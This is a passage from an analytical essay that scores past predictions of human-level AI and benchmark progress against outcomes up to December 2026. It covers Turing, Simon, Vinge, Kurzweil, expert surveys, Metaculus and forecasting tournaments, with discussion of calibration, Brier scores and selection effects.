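Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the same trend to predict greater-than-human intelligence. The abstract gives "within thirty years", or by 2023. In the text, Vinge acknowledged Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, so he gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by those dates in Vinge (2010), *The Technological Singularity*, as the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe. The encyclopedia article *Technological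 singularity* shortens his range to "some time before 2030", which omits the 2005 lower bound, the part of his forecast that has already proved correct.

Ray Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, a prediction that Armstrong and Sotala quote as a model of clear wording. In 2002 he made a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He dates the singularity, after which machines far outstrip people, to around 2045.

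In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050.

Where the table has "unstated", a scorer can try 50%, 80% and 90%, as with any bare range.

| Forecast | Claim | Range | Confidence level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | about 2000 | unstated | came true late, in 2014 or 2025 |
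| Turing, 1952 | a chance in the game with no questions barred | 2052 or later | unstated | arguably came true early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | chess champion | by 1967 | unstated | failed; happened in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | important new theorem | by 1967 | unstated | failed; happened between 1996 and 2026 |
| Good, 1959 | "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | unstated | failed |
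| Simon, 1960 | any work a person can do | by 1980 | unstated | failed |
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | over 50% | failed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | by 1987–1997 | high ("convinced") | failed |
| Good, 1970 | ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | unstated | failed |
| McCarthy, 1977 | AI, after conceptual breakthroughs | 1982–2477 | unstated | open |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | about 80% ("surprised") | open |
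| Kurzweil, 2002 | passing the Turing test | by 2029 | unstated | open; depends on the rules |
| Legg, 2011 | human-level AI | 2018–2050 | 80% | open |

Moravec's estimate, as Vinge reports it, differs because it concerns only hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with him that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand, and another suspected they might be ten billion times too weak. The fastest supercomputers are now more than ten million times as fast as in 1992. Computers therefore passed the brain long ago by the first minority's estimate but still fall well short by the second's.

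### Have machines met the old criteria?

The chess prediction is the easiest to settle. Simon and Newell expected it to come true within ten years, but it took forty. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997.

Dating the first important new theorem is harder, because it requires judging what is important and how much of the work the computer did. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. Someone who considers that too minor could instead count the Riemann hypothesis, which a proof found with AI settled in November 2026. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had given the hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date. They thought people could predict the results of steady work fairly well but not the arrival of new ideas, and they took the hypothesis's age as a hint that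 it wouldn't be solved soon. Simon and Newell's prediction was 29 years too early if the Robbins conjecture counts, and 59 years too early if only the Riemann hypothesis does.

Their other two predictions are too vague to assign dates to. According to the 1957 speech, a "competent judge" had already found music by a computer at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting, so a generous critic might say the music prediction came true at once. But psychologists still don't write most of their theories as computer programs.

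Turing's first prediction plausibly came true in either 2014 or 2025. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human after five-minute conversations. That meets the 30% figure, but the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes. IEEE Spectrum doesn't accept it as a pass, although Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks". In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-party game with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a persona. After five minutes, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%.

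The score depends on which of those dates is used. Mullins's 30% allowance would give a fifty-year forecast made in 1950 a success window from 1985 to 2015, so Turing's prediction succeeds only if the chatbot counts. A very strict judge could say that nobody has met the prediction yet, because Turing specified a computer that stores about a billion binary digits. Meta's Llama 3.1, which also passed in the 2025 experiment, has 405 billion parameters and needs thousands of times as much storage.

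The interrogators in the 2025 experiment could ask whatever they liked, so one could argue that a machine now stands a chance with no questions barred, the condition Turing set in his 1952 prediction. The same result would then make his 1950 prediction 25 years too early and his 1952 prediction 27 years too late. Anyone who thinks an unrestricted game should last longer than five minutes can reject the verdict on the 1952 prediction. The same disagreement about length will decide Kurzweil's prediction, because the rules of his bet with Kapor call for two-hour interviews.

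Turing also predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People now routinely talk about AI models thinking before they answer, but many others still contradict them.

The predictions used very different criteria for human-level AI. Simon's "any work that a man can do" includes manual jobs that robots still can't manage, so his prediction hasn't come true as worded. A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would surpass everyone who has tried, but Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass people at every intellectual activity. McCarthy gave no checkable criterion. Vinge's was broader than most, since he would also have counted computer networks that "wake up", people closely linked to computers, and biological improvements to the human mind. In 1993, he thought that a person with a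 PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so a judge who counts people working with AI could say his event has happened.

### What the surveys found

The oldest survey of AI experts gives a very different impression from the quotations. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. By then the field had seen some large failures, and Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". Of those who answered the question about human-level intelligence, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

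The largest group was right, unless human-level AI is dated to 2022 or earlier. The median answer of fifty years pointed to 2022, which would be four years early if human-level AI were dated to 2026. That closeness is partly luck, because the poll seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years. Some people who expected AI in about 35 years may have rounded up to 50, as Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism*. Little else is known about the method, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll.

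The poll is still the best evidence of what researchers believed at the time. Grace counts 63 respondents, compared with eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the original database. Armstrong and Sotala had recorded only the median expert's date, so the whole poll had the same weight as a single remark by Good. They had also entered the poll twice, because they treated a reprint of its results as another survey. The reprint appeared in a 1973 paper by Oscar Firschein and colleagues, alongside their own Delphi study of AI applications.

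No one seems to have surveyed experts on this question again until 2005. The table gives median dates for human-level AI from AI Impacts, except for the first and last rows.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | computer scientists in or near AI | 2022 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | mostly people outside AI | 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | AI researchers and others | 2056 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AGI researchers at a conference | 2040 |
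| Kruel, 2011–12 | AI researchers | 2062 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AGI researchers | 2031 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | four groups, including highly cited AI researchers | 2040 |

All the later surveys gave dates that are still in the future. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by people from similar groups, and found that about half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AGI researchers again predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers, by 31 years in Kruel's interviews.

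The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked for probabilities. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from 170 respondents were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The range from 2022 to 2075 is an 80% interval for the panel, but each year is the median of a separate set of answers, so perhaps no respondent gave all three.

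### If human-level AI is dated to 2026, 2030 or 2041

People disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, so the next table gives interval scores for several possible arrival dates. The scores are in years, and lower is better. The table covers the forecasts with both an early and a late end, and treats each as an 80% interval. It also treats them all as forecasts of the same event, which is generous to those who predicted something beyond human level.

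| Forecast | Range | Dated to 2026 | Dated to 2030 | Dated to 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | 1972–1989 | miss, 387 | miss, 427 | miss, 537 |
| Good, 1970 | 1984–2004 | miss, 240 | miss, 280 | miss, 390 |
| McCarthy, 1977 | 1982–2477 | hit, 495 | hit, 495 | hit, 495 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | hit, 25 | hit, 25 | miss, 135 |
| Legg, 2011 | 2018–2050 | hit, 32 | hit, 32 | hit, 32 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2022–2075 | hit, 53 | hit, 53 | hit, 53 |

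Good's 1970 prediction was too early even if AGI is already here, which is disputed, because nobody claims that it had arrived by 2004, when his range ended. Simon and Minsky, who gave only deadlines, were also too early. The confidence level assigned to these predictions changes only the penalty. Good's range scores 240 for a 2026 arrival when read as an 80% interval, but 108 as a 50% interval.

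Vinge's score depends the most on when human-level AI arrives. He will have the best score in the table if it arrives by 2030, but will have missed by eleven years if it arrives in 2041. He published his range when few others were willing to give one. Kurzweil's deadline for a machine to pass the Turing test is a year earlier, so he will have missed by months if one first passes in 2030.

McCarthy's range will almost certainly include the arrival date, but it is so wide that he scores worse than Good, whose range ended 22 years too early for a 2026 arrival. On a logarithmic scale the order reverses for that date, with 4.6 for McCarthy and 5.9 for Good (lower is better). It is hard to say which prediction would have been more helpful to a government deciding whether to fund AI research in the 1970s, because McCarthy's range was too wide to give any information about timing and Good's was wrong.

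Coverage adds little here because all five individual ranges depend on a single event, and two of them come from the same man. Three of the ranges contain 2026 and two contain 2041. The predictions about the chess title, the theorem and the imitation game provide a little more independent evidence. In all three cases the forecasters expected success too soon. Turing was off by at most half of his original fifty years, while chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed.

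Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018. If it hadn't arrived by then, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. His 50% forecast comes due at the end of 2028, but it will score 0.25 whether or not human-level AI has arrived. Kurzweil's deadline is the end of 2029 and Vinge's is the end of 2030, by which time judges will need to have agreed on what would fulfill these predictions.

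## How accurate are the AI forecasts made since 2016 with stated probabilities?

Since 2016, researchers have asked thousands of AI experts and forecasters for explicit probabilities, so a scorer no longer has to guess how sure each forecaster was. The early forecasts were about right on average. More recent ones have mostly underestimated what software would be able to do, especially in mathematics, and have sometimes overestimated robots and AI's effects on society. Forecasters have usually made their ranges too narrow.

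### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts and its academic partners surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about human-level AI and 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a history essay. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The 50% answer is the forecast's median, and the 10% and 90% answers are the ends of an 80% interval.

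In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked which of the survey's tasks AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could build the system within a year, so he compared these results with the forecasts for a year earlier. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine successes, and he counted ten. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. If every forecast date had been 1.5 times nearer or further away, the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 respectively, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

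The researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31.

A score of 0.19 is good, but less impressive than it looks in the comparison with 50%. Nine expected successes out of 32 is an average probability of 28%, and giving every task 28% would have scored 0.22. The expected total was also close to the actual total partly because errors cancelled out. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

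His method was rough in places. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted that as 10% for the date he was checking. He thinks this made them look worse than they were. Only eight of the tasks had a forecast of 50% or more, too few to test whether the researchers were calibrated when they were confident. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they had missed once at the 90% level by then, when they expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

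The researchers' probabilities also depended on how AI Impacts worded the question. People asked to name a date gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty hit within ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. For human-level AI within 40 years, the first wording produced an even chance and the second a 30% chance. Levermore scored only forecasts from the first wording, so his result doesn't show how the more cautious answers would have scored.

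### The same tasks in December 2026

By a rough count, AI can now do about twenty of the 29 tasks that need only software. Three more tasks need a robot. The table shows those three and six of the software tasks, with the researchers' median answers converted to years.

| Task | 50% date | 80% interval | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Software* | | | |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2017–2021 | feasible by 2019; inside |
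| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2018–2022 | apparently not done; late |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2018–2031 | done by 2023; inside |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2026 | 2019–2036 | done by 2021; inside |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2031–2071 | done in 2025; early |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2026–2106 | arguably done in 2026; at the early end |
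| *Physical* | | | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 | 2018–2026 | apparently not done; late |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2021–2031 | apparently not done; open |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 2021–2036 | done in 2026; inside |

The largest errors are in mathematics. In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. The researchers had given that less than a 10% chance of happening before 2031. They had also given a 50% chance that AI would produce publishable theorems within fifty years, and Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The question also required AI to think of the theorems itself, so a strict judge could decide that these solutions don't count.

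Robots have lagged behind software in some tasks, but not in running. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor ran the Beijing half-marathon in about 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human record. At that pace it would also beat the fastest runners over 5 km, and a robot this fast arrived almost exactly when the researchers had expected. The two remaining physical tasks both need hands. Robots can fold clothes, but none seems to do it as quickly and neatly as a professional.

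For a few tasks, the score depends more on how the question's wording is read than on the date. AI Impacts asked when AI would beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in 2019 but never established that it could beat the very best player. A scorer would record an early success if any top professional counts, but a miss if only the champion does.

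### How the later surveys moved

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that nearly all the questions stayed the same, so the answers show how opinion changed. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2056 in the first survey, about 2060 in 2022 (738 respondents), and 2047 in 2023 (2,778 respondents).

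The date therefore hardly moved in six years, then jumped 13 years in little more than one. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the second and third surveys. If researchers had expected something like it, their dates would not have changed so much. Asterisk called the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts "mind-boggling" but found it less impressive after comparing them with the 2022 survey. In summer 2022, respondents still expected AI to take years to master several language tasks that it could already do or would do within months.

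The surveys also contain contradictory forecasts. In 2023, the median date for full automation of every occupation was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. The date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 69 years sooner, although such machines could presumably do every job. Anyone who scores these forecasts in the 2040s will get opposite results from the two questions.

Before ChatGPT, other researchers had already moved some dates much earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the paper's figures for the 2016 survey. The paper suggests advances in language models as a possible reason for the change.

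### Short-range questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where thousands of people give probabilities and revise them as news comes in. The site combines their forecasts into a community forecast that gives more weight to recent answers. It also publishes its own version, which gives more weight to people with good track records and pushes the result further from 50%.

In 2023, Metaculus scored its past forecasts on AI. On 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 and the site's own version scored 0.182. A critic had called the community's performance close to chance. The company replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores badly on events that are hard to predict, since a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 50% probability always scores 0.25 on it. In a simulation where the community's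 probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

Metaculus also looked at 88 questions with a numerical answer, such as a date or a price. It scored these by treating each forecast as a long series of yes-or-no predictions ("below 10", "below 11" and so on) and averaging their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, clearly better than the 0.172 that a forecaster would have scored by spreading probability evenly over every answer the question allowed.

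However, an even spread is an easy rule to beat, because anyone who looks up the current value can do better. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) summarises a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, 41 of which asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of those 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. A harder rule to beat is to give every question a probability of 27%, the share that happened. That would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.203. Nobody knew that share in advance, but the comparison shows how little the community gained by giving different questions different probabilities.

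If those 41 outcomes were independent, so few successes would happen only about 2% of the time. They probably weren't independent, since one slow year for AI could affect many of them at once. The analysis therefore found only weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

*How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) examined 22 questions about computing hardware, research papers, benchmark scores and company finances. Forecasting closed in January 2021, and the questions resolved between June and December. If the forecasting community was calibrated, about a quarter of the outcomes should have fallen in each quarter of its probability distributions. The outcomes were spread unevenly, but a standard test found no significant difference from an even spread. A Bayesian comparison favored calibration under one assumption about how a miscalibrated community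 would behave, and miscalibration under another.

Hobbhahn judged the forecasts "decent to good" but warned that there were too few to support strong conclusions. A few outcomes, including the price of graphics chips, fell far outside the predicted range. On average, the outcomes implied about the same pace of progress as the closing forecasts.

A larger set will eventually be more informative. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, some looking more than six years ahead, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). So far, nearly all the evidence from Metaculus concerns forecasts of a year or two at most, and predicting next year's chip prices takes different skills from predicting when AI will write a bestseller.

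### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, are much easier to resolve because a published score settles the question. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June 2022. Forecasters expected AI to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition questions, but it solved 50%. They expected a score of 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and AI scored 67.5%. They were close on a test of recognising actions in videos, and slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate tampering.

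Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters he paid. The MATH result also changed some people's longer-term views. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a forecaster gives it as one reason for moving a median AI date forward to 2050.

The next group had more time to think and still made the same mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, for a tournament about threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

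| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results all depend on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

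The experts may have forecast AI more accurately because they understood it better, or only because they were more enthusiastic about it during a period when enthusiastic forecasts tended to be right. Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so we can't use it to judge whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust.

The institute now surveys experts regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has also underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The set had only fifteen problems, so these forecasts implied solving about two and five. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the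 survey closing, about five years earlier than the panel had expected.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

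The most extreme errors were in forecasts about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven prize problems. A proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a bolder forecast, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

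Todd's own forecasts help explain the pattern. He gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he thought problems with known answers might be much easier for it than problems that needed a new idea. He also admits that in early 2025 he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the fast recent trend and the slower one before it. He treated a benchmark score's rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although it was the same kind of doubling that later takes a score from 10% to 20%.

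A forecast can also predict too late a date because it leaves something out. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when AI developers would be able to afford enough computation to train human-level AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly hardware would get cheaper, but ignored the possibility that they would run each training job for longer. The essay compares her figures with estimates that the computation used in training has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year and its efficiency by a factor of 3. Together, these rates mean that developers can do nearly 11 times as much each year, so a small underestimate of either rate can make the predicted date years too late.

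### Forecasts that expected too much

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred. They graded it in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted for two years after publication would take about three. The scenario had AI solving 85% of the SWE-bench Verified coding problems by mid-2025, but the best model solved 74.5%. It also had OpenAI reaching a value of $500 billion by June 2025, which happened in October. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

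The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project averaged within categories first, so that seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate the result. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The length of coding tasks AI can do, an important measure, grew at 104% of the pace in the project's model but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, because the graph contained a mistake.

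Progress has since caught up somewhat. Todd puts it at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, citing the project's later figures, and notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion the scenario gave the leading company for that date. He also notes that the scenario showed the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median, so a somewhat slower outcome is what they expected and not a failed prediction. FutureSearch (2026) shows that three of them moved their median dates for superhuman coding AI later and later during 2025, and that two of the three moved theirs earlier again in early 2026.

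Other enthusiasts predicted benchmark results well but were less accurate about AI's real-world effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
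|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

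Forecasters in the survey also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for AI autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to each. People who expected AGI very early did about as well on the survey as people who expected it later.

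Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same split between technical and political predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario correctly described chatbots that write out their reasoning and then become agents, and it was close on the size of the largest training runs. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, but neither happened as described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI labs by mid-2026, but they still compete. Nardo thinks technical forecasters succeeded largely by extending straight lines on graphs, which are rare in politics.

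The people in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI also overestimated progress in clean energy. Experts in the field expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual amount. So a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain why they underestimated AI.

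Rodney Brooks has the best-known sceptical record. His 2018 predictions have no stated probabilities, so they can't be scored for calibration, only for whether he was too optimistic or too pessimistic. He has concluded that he was, if anything, too optimistic, mostly about machines that have to work in the physical world. He also expected the next big idea in AI after deep learning to be generally recognised between 2023 and 2027, and large language models arguably were at the start of that window. Many of his dates are "no earlier than" limits, which stay correct as long as the predicted event hasn't happened. They are a good check on claims about driverless cars, but a sceptic who used only such limits could keep a perfect record for years without knowing when anything would arrive.

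### Did the ranges contain the outcome?

The July 2021 analysis of Metaculus has the clearest result. On sixteen numerical questions about AI progress, only two outcomes fell between the community's 25th and 75th percentiles, where eight would be expected. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would do that badly about once in 500 tries. The forecasters were too sure of themselves, but they didn't lean strongly one way, as eight of the misses were on the side of faster progress and six on the side of slower progress. A Metaculus researcher later noted that the community had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst.

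Two of Steinhardt's four outcomes, the scores on MATH and MMLU, were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Todd reports that three of his five outcomes from the institute's panel fell inside his ranges, and the other two came much sooner than he expected. Three out of five would be normal for 50% intervals and unremarkable for 80% intervals, so his ranges weren't obviously too narrow.

One can sometimes show that forecasters' ranges are too narrow before the outcomes are known. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to give 90% intervals for about thirty questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of entrants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Suppose six of ten readers had answered 10–40% and the other four 60–90%. At most six of the ten ranges could then contain the result,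 although nine should.

Carlini (2025) examined readers' actual answers to that question and found that at most half of the ranges could be right, whatever the outcome. One such result could be bad luck, but the ranges were similarly narrow on every question, and people can't disagree that much on everything and still be right 90% of the time. Readers were free to give wider ranges, even "0 to 100%". Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI lab would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, and OpenAI had reached $500 billion by October 2025.

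| Ranges | Nominal level | Contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community, numerical AI questions up to July 2021 | 50% | 2 of 16 |
| Steinhardt's commissioned forecasts for June 2022 | 90% | 2 of 4 |
| Carlini's readers on the programming contest | 90% | at most half |

Part of the reason is that forecasters don't allow for each other's views. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. With an equal split, the panel's combined distribution has a standard deviation about 1.4 times a typical expert's, so an expert who took colleagues' disagreement as seriously as her own doubts would make her ranges about 40% wider.

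That would have corrected some of the misses on Metaculus, which were in both directions. It would have done little for the researchers who predicted a famous proof for the 2050s, which was too late, or for those who expected robots to fold laundry by 2021, which was too early.

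## How much of the record is produced by selection?

Nearly everyone who predicted human-level AI for a year that has passed was too early. That would be true even if forecasters had been right on average, because a prediction that is too late can't be proved wrong until the event happens. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to publish a date and to work in the field. Graders who know what happened can read the same vague sentence as a hit or a miss. These effects account for much of AI forecasters' reputation for optimism, but they don't excuse anyone who gave a narrow range and missed it.

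### Nine forecasters and one event

Suppose that in 2000 nine forecasters each predicted a year for human-level AI, at five-year intervals from 2010 to 2050, and it arrives in 2030. Their median is right and their errors average zero, but nobody can know that before 2030.

| Checked at the end of | Forecasts that can be judged | Too early | Exactly right | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
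| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

By December 2026, four of the nine dates have passed. All four were too early, by what will turn out to be an average of 12.5 years. A critic could truthfully write that every one of these forecasts to come due has missed in the same direction.

Until an event happens, the only forecasts that can have failed are those that put it too early, because any forecast date that has already passed must come before the event. This is true however good the forecasters are, so a record in which every miss is too early is not evidence of bias. Sceptics benefit from the same logic. Someone who said "not before 2020" has already been proved right, and someone who says "not before 2040" can't be proved wrong until AI arrives.

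A more informative measure is the share of all predicted dates, past and future, that have already passed. In the example, four of the nine dates have passed, which is compatible with a perfect median. If seven had passed without AI arriving, the median would certainly have been too early.

Only 15 of the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2012 had failed by then. AI Impacts gives 2030 as the median predicted date in both the original database and the cleaned version, so at least half of the dates are still to come. The database therefore can't yet show that the typical prediction in it was too early. But the six predictions made before 1980 were all too early, since their dates had all passed by 2010.

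### Why 95 predictions are not 95 tests

Suppose each of the nine forecasters had given a range of ten years either side of their date. If AI arrives in 2030, five of the nine ranges contain that year. If a war halts chip production and AI arrives in 2065, none do. The forecasters' judgement in 2000 was the same in both cases. But someone who treated the ranges as nine independent 80% intervals would find five hits only slightly disappointing, and would calculate that a calibrated group had a one in two million chance of getting none.

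Statisticians have a formula for how much information is left when outcomes are related. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, then *n* forecasts are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 95 predictions are worth about nine. With 0.5, they are worth two. Nobody can measure the correlation from a single event, so the 95 predictions can't be tested like forecasts of 95 events.

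The forecasters' opinions weren't independent either. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned database came from three groups. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who mostly knew each other from the 1990s, and 23 from people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

A set of different milestones is much more useful than a single event because it can show errors in both directions. Levermore's check of the 2016 survey could do this because it counted both the tasks AI had done and the ones it hadn't.

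Milestones can still depend on each other, and a scorer can inflate their number by splitting sentences. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), volunteers graded 172 statements from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They treated his prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil a 50% success rate for a sentence whose main claim was wrong. Another reader pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes, and nearly all would succeed or fail together.

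### Whose dates get written down

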